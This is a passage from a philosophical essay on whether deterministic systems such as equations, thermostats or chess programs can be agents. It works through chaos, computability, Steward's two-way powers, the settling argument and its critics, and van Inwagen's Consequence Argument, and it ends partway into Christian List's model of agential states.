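# Whether a Larger Deterministic System Can Become an Agent, and Where the Threshold Would Lie

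## What determinism, scale and agency mean here

In a deterministic system, the complete present state and the laws allow exactly one next state. Clockwork and computer programs that take no random input come close to this ideal. An agent is something that can act toward goals. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about whether a deterministic system can be an agent. Those who think some can also disagree about where the threshold lies.

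Sceptics argue that an equation such as x' = 2x turns one number into another without wanting anything. Adding a second equation doesn't change this, and they see no reason why a billion would. The usual reply is that a single neuron doesn't want anything either, while a person, who has tens of billions of them, plainly does. The sceptic can answer that brains may not be deterministic, or that a brain is more than a large number of neurons. Both sides rely on the words "determinism", "scale" and "agency", each of which has several senses that are easy to confuse.

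### A rule worked by hand

A system is deterministic, in the sense used here, if each of its states has exactly one successor. For example, a system with three states is deterministic if it always goes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. Starting at 1, it runs 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. If state 1 could lead to either 2 or 3, the system would not be deterministic, even if the rule gave each option a probability. If state 3 led to 2 instead of 1, the run would be 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 and so on. The system would still be deterministic because each state would have one successor, but state 2 would have two possible predecessors, so the current state would not always determine the previous one.

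The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* says a world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes how they go thereafter. The state of a smaller system is often not enough to fix its future, because something outside the system can affect it. In the entry's example, Mary looks up at night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix her decision, because the starlight had not yet reached it. Similarly, the state of a program that reads a keyboard does not fix what the program does next, but its state and the keystrokes together do, which is what people mean when they call such a program deterministic.

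A system governed by precise equations is not necessarily deterministic. The physicist and philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a frictionless dome of a particular shape. Newton's laws allow the ball to stay there indefinitely or to start sliding at any moment in any direction, though some philosophers doubt that the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Quantum mechanics raises a larger doubt about determinism. Murthy and Usha Devi (2026) explain in *Causality, determinism and predictability* that the quantum state of an isolated system evolves deterministically, while an individual measurement generally has only probable outcomes. Whether the universe is deterministic remains an open question, but the question about agency can be studied without settling it, because engineers build machines that are deterministic for every practical purpose.

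Determinism is also different from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. Suppose a chess program is in danger of losing its queen. If the loss were fated, the program would lose the queen whatever move it made. Under determinism, the program's move helps determine whether it loses the queen.

### Prediction and computation

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in nature, and wrote that "the future as well as the past would be present to its eyes". The image makes determinism vivid, and it has encouraged people to equate determinism with predictability ever since. A one-line rule is enough to separate them. The logistic map takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with x' = 4x(1 − x). From 0.3 the next value is 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the one after that is 4 × 0.84 × 0.16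 = 0.5376. At no step is there a second option. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one part in three thousand:

| Step | Start at 0.3000 | Start at 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8402 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

By step 14 one run is near the bottom of the range and the other is almost exactly at the top. The standard measure of this separation is the Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithmic rate at which neighbouring runs move apart. According to *On a generalization of the logistic map*, the exponent for this map is ln 2 for almost every starting value, so a small gap doubles at each step on average. A gap of 0.0001 needs about thirteen doublings to fill the whole range, which matches the table. Measuring the start ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast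 by only about three steps.

The map also has an exact formula, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿπθ), where θ depends on the starting value. The formula gives step 1,000 without computing the steps between. But each doubling of θ discards its leading binary digit, so predicting step 1,000 requires knowing θ to roughly a thousand binary digits. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting value chaos, and as Murthy and Usha Devi write, "Chaos does not destroy determinism". Determinism is a property of the system, while predictability also depends on what an observer can measure and calculate. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. For example, a coin loaded so heavily that it lands heads 999 times in 1,000 is easy to predict, but it is not deterministic if its tosses are truly random.

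Ordinary computers can also be deterministic but hard to predict. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) treated computers as deterministic dynamical systems and tried to forecast how running programs would load the memory and processor. Forecasting worked for some simple programs but failed for more complex ones such as gcc, a widely used compiler.

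Computability is distinct from determinism. A function is computable if a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, can work out its value for any input. *Foreword to A Computable Universe* (Penrose, 2012) uses this definition. Penrose had earlier devised a toy universe that is deterministic but not computable, which klen describes in a physics forum discussion, *computability in classical physics*. The state is a pair of whole numbers (m, n). If a certain universal program eventually halts when it runs on m, the next state is (m + 1, n). If the program runs for ever, the next state is (n + 1, m). Exactly one of these holds, so there is exactly one next state. Yet no algorithm can tell, for every m, whether the program halts, so no computer can work out the next state in every case.

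The example is contrived, but more familiar equations have a related property. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability of solutions* (2022) gives a theorem that a solution of the wave equation can start from computable data and take a non-computable value at a computable place and time. It is unclear how far this applies to physical waves because, as Penrose points out, mathematicians have no single accepted notion of computability for real numbers.

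A system can be unpredictable even when every step is computable. Whether a run ever enters a certain region may be determined, yet no general method can establish it in advance. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) calls this a stronger kind of unpredictability than chaos, since it persists "even from total knowledge of the initial condition". Speed also limits prediction. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, asked whether one universal computer could always obtain a result sooner than the process it was forecasting. It could not, because one of the programs that produce a given result on that computer is the fastest. Forecasting that program would require a still faster one, so for some processes there is no quicker way to get the result than to let them run.

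### States and levels of description

A state specifies everything needed, along with the laws, to determine what happens next. For a stone in flight, that means its position and momentum. A photograph shows only the position, so a rising stone can look exactly like a falling one. Physicists call the set of all possible states the phase space, and as the system changes over time, it traces a path through that space.

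Observers rarely have the full state. Under the earlier rule 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, suppose an observer cannot tell 1 from 2, so she calls both "low" and calls 3 "high". Grouping detailed states like this is called coarse-graining. Her record reads low, low, high, low, low, high. Low is sometimes followed by low and sometimes by high, so the present state in her description no longer determines the next one, although the system has not changed. If she remembers the last two steps, she can predict the next one again, because high comes after two lows in a row and at no other time. Other groupings don't require this memory. In a cycle through states 1 to 6, an observer who records only "odd" or "even" sees the two alternate strictly.

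A physical version is a billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses in its discussion of chaos. The idealised ball obeys Newton's laws exactly. If we divide the table into quarters and note every thirty seconds which quarter holds the ball, the sequence looks highly random. It looks nothing like random if we use two-centimetre squares and note the ball's position every tenth of a second. The philosopher Patrick Suppes concluded from theorems about systems of this kind that, for some processes, a deterministic and an indeterministic analysis fit equally well, however many observations one makes. John Winnie disputes that conclusion, and the billiard example partly supports him, since finer observations reveal that the ball's motion is deterministic.

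A level of description is a choice of which differences between states to count. One can describe a running computer by its electrons, its logic gates, the variables in its program or the chess moves on its screen. There can be more than one way to connect these levels. In *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) call the step from physical states to the variables of a computation a decoding map. An engineer chooses this map before building a digital computer, but nobody chose one for a brain, a cell or an ant colony. Wolpert and Korbel argue that a single system can often count as performing many different computations, even infinitely many, depending on the map. If the same freedom extends to goals, there may be more than one correct answer to what a system is trying to do.

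### Three things people call scale

"Larger" can mean more components, more connections between them, or more running time. A thousand logistic maps, each with its own starting value, form a system with a thousand components, but if none affects any other, understanding one is enough to understand them all. If each map's next value instead depends partly on the values of other maps, the system still has a thousand components, but 499,500 pairs of them could interact. Running a single map for a million steps instead of ten increases only the running time, without adding components or connections.

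The three are partly connected. A deterministic system with a finite number of states and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. A row of ten cells that each hold 0 or 1 has 1,024 joint states, so it must repeat a state within 1,024 steps. With forty cells, the limit is about a trillion steps. The number of components therefore limits how long a closed system can keep doing anything new.

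Some cellular automata, grids of simple cells that all follow one rule, can perform complex computations given enough space and time. In Rule 110, each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours, according to a table of eight entries. Stephen Wolfram argued, and Matthew Cook later proved, that with an endless row of cells and a suitably encoded input, this rule can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. However, a system's size does not determine whether it behaves chaotically. *The Implications of Interactions for Science and Philosophy* (2011) lists the logistic map as simple and chaotic, and certain cellular automata as complex and not chaotic. A large brain usually differs from a small one in more than one kind of scale, as does a large neural network from its predecessor.

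### Agency and three test cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that, in a very broad sense, agency is almost everywhere, because things act on one another whenever one causes a change in another. In this sense, acid acting on zinc is an agent, and so is a deterministic system of any size that causes a change in something else. Much of analytic philosophy since Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson has used a far narrower sense, the capacity for intentional action. The standard theory explains this capacity by "the right functional organization", in which beliefs, desires and intentions cause the right movements in the right way.

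The phrase "in the right way" matters because a movement may fit a goal, and even be caused by it, without being an action. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The climber's intention to let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The intention has caused exactly the movement that would carry it out, but the climber has not acted.

The narrow sense is too narrow for biologists who attribute to bacteria a minimal form of agency that requires no mental representations. A workable notion between the extremes is the capacity to act toward goals. It excludes acid and zinc but leaves open what makes a movement an act or an outcome a goal. The rival definitions differ on both points.

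Free will, consciousness and moral responsibility are further questions. We can ask whether a dog is acting to get at its food without asking whether it could have done otherwise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes free agency as a more refined kind of agency, along with autonomy and self-control. Someone can call a bacterium an agent without claiming that it experiences anything. Moral responsibility depends on whether praise or blame is fitting, and a toddler who reaches for a biscuit acts toward a goal well before anyone would hold him responsible. Some philosophers do tie agency closely to freedom, because they think an action must begin in a power of the agent that no chain of events can explain.

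Three deterministic systems make useful test cases. The first is a falling stone. Its position and velocity, together with the law of gravity, determine its path. If someone slides a shelf under it, it stops on the shelf. The stone is enormous if we measure size by number of atoms, since a kilogram of quartz contains about 3 × 10²⁵ atoms.

A thermostat has fewer atoms that matter to its behaviour. It might turn a heater on below 19 °C, turn it off above 21 °C and otherwise leave it unchanged. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, so the state must include the heater's setting as well as the temperature. If someone opens a window in winter, the heater stays on longer.

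The chess program works through its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions at the end, for instance by counting pieces, and selects the move whose worst outcome has the highest score. If it uses no random numbers, it makes the same move in the same position every time. If the opponent defends a piece it was attacking, it may well attack a different one next. People say that a stone "wants" to reach the ground only as a joke. They say half-jokingly that a thermostat "tries" to keep the room warm, and they say that the program "wants my bishop" without noticing. Whether these habits of speech reflect a real difference between the three is part of the dispute.

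### The possible answers

Strict sceptics hold that agency requires non-determinism. On their view, a system with only one possible next state has nothing to decide, however large it is, so none of the three test cases is an agent.

People who accept that deterministic systems can be agents have to say what distinguishes those that are from those that are not. One proposal is that agency appears once a system has enough neurons, parameters or rules. Its defenders have to say what to count, since counting atoms would favour the stone. Another proposal, which includes the standard theory of action, is that agency depends on organisation, so a few suitably arranged parts could be enough and a heap of any size would not be. A third makes agency depend on an observer's description, as with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs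 and goals. The chess program may then be an agent to its opponent and a pattern of voltages to the engineer who repairs the machine. Finally, agency may come in degrees, with the thermostat having a little and the chess program more, in which case any sharp threshold is a convention.

Several of these can be true together. A certain organisation might need a minimum number of parts, in which case the number would matter only because the organisation could not exist with fewer. Organisation can also be more or less complete, which would give degrees of agency. The demand for non-determinism is the exception, because if it is right, no deterministic system is an agent and there is no threshold.

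## The argument that agency needs an undetermined future

Philosophers who worry about determinism usually worry about free will or moral responsibility. The Consequence Argument, for instance, holds that nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so nobody controls actions that follow from them. Helen Steward's *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility* (2012) defends Agency Incompatibilism, the view that a deterministic world could not contain agents of any kind. On this view, questions of blame would never arise in such a world, because nobody in it would be doing anything. According to Randolph Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism*, a reply to her book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, Steward counts as agency not only dancing and making decisions but also scratching one's head absent-mindedly, and the activities of cows, spiders and perhaps earthworms.

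### The agency scheme and two-way powers

The standard theory of action is compatible with determinism, since a chain of beliefs, desires and intentions can make a movement inevitable and still cause it in the right way. Steward rejects the theory, arguing that nobody has explained "the right way" without circularity or counterexamples. The theory also fits badly with much of what people do, such as pacing up and down a room for no reason. And it relies on the notion of "bodily movements", although we don't say that a clock or a computer has a body. She argues that saying something has a body already treats it as an agent, so the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain.

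She starts instead from the way human minds sort the things they meet. Some of those things get special treatment, which she calls the agency scheme. We regard an agent as:

1. a source of its own motion;
2. a centre of subjectivity, if only a rudimentary one;
3. something to which mental concepts apply, from perceiving, wanting and trying up to believing and intending;
4. the owner and controller of a body;
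5. a suitable thing to call "he" or "she".

People can use a concept like this without having a word for it. Many young children deny that humans are animals, yet they expect both humans and animals to breathe, eat and feel pain, so they have a concept that covers both. Steward cites research in developmental psychology to argue that infants as young as three months use the agency scheme.

Her account of agency conflicts with determinism because of what she thinks it takes to be a source of motion, although none of the five items mentions determinism. In the agency scheme, as she describes it, no desire or decision, however strong or firm, can produce a voluntary movement by itself. The agent still has to act, and may not. She offers weakness of will as evidence, since we readily understand how someone can have every reason to do something, want to do it, and fail to. A determinist can reply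 that some other desire was stronger at the time, so the evidence is not decisive.

An agent therefore needs a two-way power. *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (Steward 2020) defines this as a power that an agent can either exercise or not exercise at a given moment, with all prior conditions held fixed. Water has only a one-way power to dissolve copper sulphate, because it must do so in the right conditions. A person with the ability and the opportunity to sing can either sing or not. A chess program can move its bishop or its knight only in the sense that it would move one in some positions and the other in others. With the position, the code and the contents of memory fixed, it can make only one move. Its powers are therefore one-way by Steward's definition, even if it evaluates many moves.

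### The settling argument

Clarke reconstructs Steward's main argument from her book. In numbered steps it runs:

1. Something acts only if, when it acts, some matter is up to it.
2. A matter is up to an agent at that time only if the agent settles it then.
3. An agent can settle a matter at a time only if nothing earlier has settled it.
4. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature have already settled every matter.
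5. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

Much of the argument depends on what "settle" means, and Clarke suggests a definition that Steward might accept. An action at time *t* settles whether *p* is true if the action, given the laws of nature, guarantees *p* or guarantees not-*p*, and nothing that existed before *t* guarantees either. Suppose Ann raises her arm at noon. Her action settles whether she does so, provided nothing before noon guaranteed that she would or wouldn't. In a deterministic world, the complete state of things at any earlier time, even a billion years before, guaranteed that she would. The same is true of every other action, so no action in a deterministic world settles anything under this definition.

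The argument is about a deterministic universe, but it also applies to a deterministic system inside an indeterministic one. Outside events can influence a program that reads a keyboard, but once a key press has arrived, the program has nothing left to settle.

Making a deterministic system larger does not give it a second possible future. If the present joint state of a system of *n* components fixes each component's next value, those *n* values make up exactly one next joint state. Adding another component with a deterministic rule of its own still leaves exactly one next joint state. The same is true with a billion components, more connections or a longer running time. If the settling argument is sound, then no number of equations or lines of code, however arranged, could amount to an agent. Steward draws the line in much the same place, saying that our activities are quite unlike those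 of vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers or even computers.

### The cat and the mouse

For Steward, something counts as an action only if there is some description of it, possibly a very fine-grained one, under which the agent was able not to do it. An animal driven by instinct can meet this requirement. Steward accepts that a bored cat which spots a mouse in the grass may be unable to refrain from stalking it, but the cat can still vary its route and speed, how often it stops to reassess, and where it crouches.

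She treats human compulsion the same way. A parent whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stop themselves running in, but could use the front door or the back and search upstairs or downstairs first. An addict who cannot resist a dose of heroin can inject it into either arm.

Such alternatives look trivial. The philosopher John Martin Fischer argues that an alternative matters to moral responsibility only if it helps explain why the person is responsible, and the choice of arm plainly doesn't. Steward replies that the alternatives matter to agency, and to responsibility only because responsibility requires an agent. In her view, if the past had fixed every detail of the cat's movements, the cat would have contributed nothing. This answers Fischer but will not persuade someone who doubts the settling argument. Even if the cat's position, what it sees and the state of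 its brain fix its route exactly, it still watches the mouse, corrects its course and keeps low. Those look like contributions, and the cat makes them whether or not it could have taken another route.

### Why chance alone does not make an agent

If an open future were enough for agency, a lump of radium would be an agent, since on the usual view nothing determines when its atoms decay. Steward accepted in her book that radium might have two-way powers, but she withdrew this in 2020. She now argues that radium has a general power to emit radiation, but doesn't have the power at a particular moment to emit radiation at that moment. By contrast, if someone drops salt into a bowl of water, the water starts dissolving it then, because of what water is like. No circumstance triggers the radium, and nothing about the atom at the moment it decays explains why it decays then and not an hour later,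 so the radium isn't exercising any power over the timing of its decay.

On Steward's view, non-determinism is therefore necessary but not sufficient for agency. In The Philosophers' Magazine, she describes agency as a power of living things "of a certain degree and type of complexity". Green plants fall short because, given the right conditions, they cannot help photosynthesising. Spiders may qualify. In an Australian rainforest, Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched a jumping spider of the genus *Portia* try and fail to lure another spider from the centre of its web. *Portia* went out of sight for about an hour, reappeared on a rock above the web, let herself down on a thread and swung in to eat the other spider. Steward takes this to suggest planning, a sense of space and an intention that lasted while the prey was out of view. She says that the goal came from instinct, but that *Portia*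 herself settled how to achieve it.

*Portia*'s detours are good evidence that the spider pursues a goal flexibly, but they are not evidence that she could have taken a different route if everything inside and around her had been exactly the same, because nobody can recreate those conditions to check. A deterministic route-finding program also takes detours that lead it away from its target for a while. Steward's threshold is a kind of biological organisation, for which she gives no numerical value, and the behaviour she uses to illustrate it does not show that crossing it requires an undetermined future.

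### Two senses of "settle"

Clarke accepts that cows and spiders are agents, and he grants for the sake of argument that agents settle matters when they act. But he objects that "settle" has several senses, and that Steward hasn't shown that agency involves the sense her argument needs.

In her book, Steward discusses a row of four dominoes in which someone knocks over the first. People might say that the fall of the third settles whether the fourth falls, even though the first push had already made that outcome inevitable. Steward allows this way of talking, but answers that her argument is about settling a matter *at a time*, which an event can do only if nothing settled the matter earlier.

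Clarke replies with another case, in which he wants to know whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy. He reads about it, talks to knowledgeable people and makes up his mind. He thereby settles what he believes, though not what Oswald did, and he does so at a particular time, since his mind was not made up before. If determinism is true, conditions in the remote past had already guaranteed that he would come to this belief at this moment. The matter was then settled all along in one sense but unsettled in another until he made up his mind, which is not a contradiction because these are two kinds of settling.

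The phrase "up to you" is just as flexible. When Clarke and his wife go for a walk, they agree that the route is up to her. When a graduate student asks whether she may arrange her studies in a certain way, and the handbook neither requires nor forbids it, Clarke tells her it is up to her. Neither remark seems to commit him to a view about physics.

This leaves a gap between the argument's second and third steps. It is plausible that agents settle matters if settling is the kind of thing Clarke does when he makes up his mind, and that nothing can settle a matter twice if settling means being the first thing to guarantee the outcome. The argument works only if both steps are true in the same sense of "settle". Clarke adds that attacking the standard theory of action does not help Steward, because determinism implies nothing about what actions are. Someone could agree with her that whole animals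 cause their own movements and still think that the past determines when they do.

The chess program's code and the position likewise fix its move before the search begins, but the program doesn't select the move until the search ends. We can therefore say that the search settles the move in Clarke's second sense. This doesn't show that the program is an agent, since dominoes also settle things in that sense, but determinism would no longer be the reason to deny that it is one.

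In a symposium on her book in *Res Philosophica*, Steward (2014, *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*) gives up the appeal to time, agreeing that a person can settle something at a given moment in one sense even if it was already settled in another. She also concedes that she assumed too quickly that all her opponents would rely on the standard theory. *Reply to Sean Clancy* similarly calls the charge that she took on a weaker opponent than she might have "probably fair in many ways". But Steward denies that she left her own reading of "settle" undefended. She says it is an empirical question which sense belongs to our concept of agency, and she answers it in a later chapter of the book with evidence from developmental psychology and common intuitions, though she doesn't claim that the evidence is conclusive. That chapter lists four features of the mature concept, the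 fourth being that an agent's actions are not merely the inevitable consequence of what came before.

This answers the charge that she offered no argument, but it only partly answers Clarke's point. The settling argument looked like a proof, but it now depends on experiments that would have to show that people think an agent could have done otherwise with everything inside and outside it unchanged. An infant who expects some things to start moving by themselves has grasped only that they are sources of motion. A wind-up toy also starts moving by itself, and its machinery allows only one outcome. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has run studies close to this question, but Steward says she found his evidence inadequate too.

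Even if the ordinary concept of an agent includes an open future, that part of the concept might be mistaken. People once assumed that solid tables contained no empty space, and they went on calling tables solid after physicists found otherwise. Steward leaves room for a similar revision. She writes that if physicists ever proved determinism beyond dispute, she would have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. She doesn't say she would conclude that there are no agents. That makes the open future look more like part of a theory about agents than a requirement for being one.

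### Wholes that move their parts

Steward also argues from how an animal relates to its own parts. For her to type a paragraph, eight fingers must reach the right keys at the right times while she stays upright, watches the screen and thinks of what to say. Earlier events in her neurons may explain each of these, but those events also have to occur together, and tracing them further back only moves the coincidence to an earlier time. In an example she takes from Aristotle, a man goes to a well and meets the ruffians who kill him. There may be full explanations of why he was there and why they were, but none of why they met. She argues that we can accept a coincidence at the well, but not in the coordination of an animal's body. The explanation has to mention the whole animal, which organises its parts. Philosophers call this top-down causation. In her book she held that there would be no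 room for it if each microscopic state necessitated the next.

Helen Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, replies that a microscopic state can be sufficient for the next one without including every cause. When Jane takes a beer from the fridge, the state of her neurons may guarantee that her arm moves, but her wanting a beer can also be a cause if she would have left the fridge alone without that desire. Christian List has built an account of choice on related ideas. Beebee adds that a remote whirlpool that no animal will disturb could be deterministic and still affect the water in it exactly as any other whirlpool does. Steward herself says that a car can demolish a wall even though facts about its speed and mass were enough to bring the wall down, and Beebee sees no reason why an animal should not be a cause in the same way.

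Steward replies that some top-down causation could exist in a deterministic world, but that an agent must settle what happens as well as cause it. The mass of a stone is relevant to whether the stone breaks a window, and that doesn't make the stone an agent. But her argument then depends on settling again, so Clarke's discussion of settling applies here too. If the other kinds of top-down causation can be deterministic, the coordination of eight fingers gives no independent reason to think that agency can't be.

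Beebee also notices that Steward's account of settling doesn't require the kind of indeterminism Steward defends. Steward thinks the laws of nature fix neither what agents will do nor the probabilities of their actions, a position Beebee calls radical indeterminism. But settling, as Steward explains it, requires only that nothing earlier guarantees the outcome, and an ordinary chance event meets that condition.

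Steward's view of natural law makes radical indeterminism less strange than it sounds. In *Free Will*, Steward and Law discuss whether the success of physics supports determinism, and Steward replies that planets are a special case. If someone lets go of a $100 bill in St Mark's Square in Venice, an example she takes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, the best anyone could offer is a spread of probabilities for where it will land. She thinks it rash to infer from "little oases of predictability" that the laws dictate everything. She says the laws apply to her body without exception but may only limit what she does. This is a fair warning against assuming universal determinism, but it doesn't support the case for agency in equations and code, because engineers deliberately build digital computers to be predictable.

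### Slack in physics

Kevin Mitchell, who works in genetics and neuroscience at Trinity College Dublin, defends a view similar to Steward's on scientific grounds. In his book *Free Agents* (2023), he argues that physics leaves the future open and that organisms evolved to make use of that openness. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), Potter, Ellis and Mitchell set out the physics in more detail. They criticize, among other views, what they call determinism-plus-randomness, in which events normally follow one another inevitably but a random quantum event occasionally interrupts the sequence. They think indefiniteness is present everywhere and at all times.

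The argument begins with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. A particle's position and momentum cannot both have exact values, so the argument's proponents conclude that there is never an exact, complete state from which the laws of physics could determine a single future. They also hold that nothing beforehand fixes the outcome of a quantum measurement.

Potter and colleagues reject many philosophers' objection that quantum indeterminacy is irrelevant to brains because quantum effects disappear in large objects. They argue that nobody has established determinism even for large objects, and cite the historian Marij van Strien, who found that physicists before the quantum era treated determinism mostly as an expectation or a working assumption. They also point out that decoherence, the process in which contact with the surroundings suppresses quantum interference, explains why nobody sees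 a cat that is both alive and dead, but not which of the two we find. This selection happens constantly, for instance whenever light strikes a pigment molecule in the eye.

They also reject the argument that small random events average out. That argument has some merit. In a million fair coin tosses, the share of heads falls within a tenth of a percentage point of one half about 95 times in 100. But averaging works well only when the events are largely independent and nothing magnifies them, and chaotic systems such as the logistic map magnify small differences. How much quantum noise affects an animal's choices has to be measured, because general arguments about physics can't settle it.

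### The objection from chance

Even if the future is open in the way Mitchell and his co-authors say, it is unclear how that could help anyone act. Suppose two cats in exactly the same state face the same mouse, and one goes left while the other goes right. Nothing about either cat explains the difference, so it looks like luck.

Chance can reduce control. If a thermostat that always set the heater correctly began to ignore the temperature one time in ten and use a truly random coin toss instead, its future would become undetermined, but it would also choose the wrong setting about 5 per cent of the time. Chance can help in other cases, such as when a fox is trying to predict a hare's movements, though a deterministic pseudo-random generator might serve the hare equally well.

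Potter and colleagues accept that isolated random events give an agent no control. They propose asking instead how an agent, if many futures are always physically possible, gets the one it wants and prevents all the others. Potter takes up this question in his doctoral thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025), which Mitchell supervised. He addresses five versions of the luck objection. In one of them, the agent disappears, because if all her reasons leave the decision open and nothing else about her decides it, she seems to be absent when the decision is made. Potter draws on neuroscience, psychology and decision theory for a model of deliberation in which several actions are physically open and the agent has enough control to choose among them. He concludes that such choices are "neither pre-determined nor lucky".

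He may be right that a choice can be open and still under control. A person who weighs two jobs carefully and takes the better one isn't merely lucky, even if there was a small chance that she would take the other. But her control comes from the weighing, and a deterministic system can weigh options too. The new question about control also gives no reason to think that agency needs openness. If agency consists in preventing unwanted futures, a system that prevented all but one would seem to have more of it, not less. Openness gives organisms a problem to solve, and perhaps a source of variety, but it doesn't make them agents.

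Steward can answer part of the objection. *Précis of A Metaphysics for Freedom* (Steward 2014) doesn't require that someone with overwhelming reasons to do one thing could have done the opposite with the same reasons. It requires only that the individual action could have failed to occur. So it isn't luck that the parent runs into the burning house. But the objection still applies to the details of how the parent does it. If nothing beforehand decides between the front door and the back, Steward needs to explain why taking the front door is something the parent does rather than something that happens in the parent, like the decay of a radium atom. She concedes that microscopic indeterminism doesn't explain this. Her explanation is that the whole animal controls its parts, but she hasn't shown that such control needs indeterminism.

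### Deterministic readings of quantum mechanics

The claim that physics leaves the future open is also less secure than Potter and colleagues suggest. Some theories add hidden variables, facts beyond the quantum state that determine each outcome. A theorem John Bell proved in 1964 excludes only local hidden variables, roughly those that rule out instantaneous influence at a distance, though Potter and colleagues say it seems to exclude hidden variables in general. Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, allows such influence. Every particle has an exact position at all times, a wave guides all the particles together, and the whole system evolves deterministically. The theory makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, and in it the uncertainty principle limits only what observers can know about the exact state.

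The many-worlds interpretation is also deterministic. Every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Potter and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why only one outcome occurs in the universe we experience. Its defenders answer that observers in every branch see a single outcome. Bohm's theory is hard to reconcile with relativity, and it is hard to explain what probability means in many-worlds if every outcome occurs. But no experiment has refuted either theory.

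If agency requires real indeterminism, then whether a cat acts when it stalks a mouse depends on which of these theories is true, even though the cat's behavior and the results of every experiment so far would be the same under each. Steward replies that physicists alone can't settle the matter, because determinism is a claim about all facts, including biological and economic ones, and whether physics fixes them all is disputed in metaphysics. She is right that the claim that physics fixes them all needs an argument, but her opponents can reply that denying it needs one too.

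If, on the other hand, indefiniteness is everywhere, then it is in transistors as well as neurons, and no physical computer is strictly deterministic, even one that runs its program identically a million times. An open future for particles would therefore not distinguish the cat from the computer. Engineers design the computer so that the indefiniteness almost never affects the program, while Mitchell thinks organisms use it. Whether the computer has more than one possible next state then depends on whether we describe its particles or its program.

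## The argument that choices exist at a coarser level of description

The philosopher Christian List thinks people may be deterministic as collections of particles but still have open choices at the level where we describe what they want and do. A computer can be the opposite, indeterministic as a collection of particles but deterministic as a program. List's view is partly an answer to the Consequence Argument, whose most discussed version is Peter van Inwagen's.

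### Van Inwagen's seven steps

The argument, as Cyr and Gilley (2025) set it out in *No Easy Compatibilism*, uses a "no choice" operator, N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. There are two rules for reasoning with it:

- Rule Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np.
- Rule Beta: if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq.

Alpha covers cases like 2 + 2 = 4. For Beta, suppose nobody has a choice about whether a storm arrives, or about whether the harbour floods if one arrives. Then nobody has a choice about whether the harbour floods.

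Let P describe the complete state of the world before people existed, let L be all the laws of nature, and let Q be a true statement about something a person does, such as "Ann raises her arm at noon".

1. Necessarily, if P and L are true, then Q is true. (This is what determinism means.)
2. Necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, Q is true. (A rearrangement of step 1.)
3. N(if P, then if L then Q). (From 2, by Alpha.)
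4. NP. (Premise: the past is fixed.)
5. N(if L then Q). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
6. NL. (Premise: the laws are fixed.)
7. NQ. (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

Q could be any action, so nobody in a deterministic world ever has a choice about what they do. If P is instead the board position and the contents of memory, and L is the code, the same steps lead to the conclusion that the chess program has no choice about its next move.

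Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta in which nobody tosses a coin. Nobody has a choice about its not landing heads, because nobody can make a tossed coin land heads, and the same is true of tails. Alpha and Beta then imply that nobody has a choice about its landing neither way. But people did have a choice about that, because anyone could have tossed it. Van Inwagen revised the argument in response, and philosophers still dispute its two premises. Some compatibilists deny that the past is fixed. They say that Ann could have kept her arm down, and that if she had, the past would have been different. Others say that the laws would have been different. Neither group thinks that she can change the past or break a law, but many philosophers still find both positions hard to believe.

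The argument concludes that Ann couldn't have done otherwise, which threatens her agency only if an agent must have alternatives. Steward thinks an agent must, because she takes agency to be a two-way power. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) is inclined to agree, with the slogan "no choice, no agency", but he and Steward disagree about where to look for the alternatives.

### One physical future, several agent-level futures

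If determinism is true, only one future is physically possible. To conclude that only one action is possible for the agent, one has to assume that physical possibility limits what is possible for the agent. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2014), List calls this the linking assumption and argues that it is false.

He distinguishes a physical state, which includes every physical detail, from an agential state, which includes only what a theory of behaviour would mention, such as a person's beliefs, desires and surroundings. The physical state fixes the agential state, so two people can't differ in what they want without some physical difference. But many physical states can realise the same agential state. For example, a person's neurons could be arranged in many slightly different ways while she still wanted coffee.

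The smallest model that makes the point has four physical states:

| Physical state now | Agential state now | Next physical state | Next agential state |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | A | p3 | B |
| p2 | A | p4 | C |

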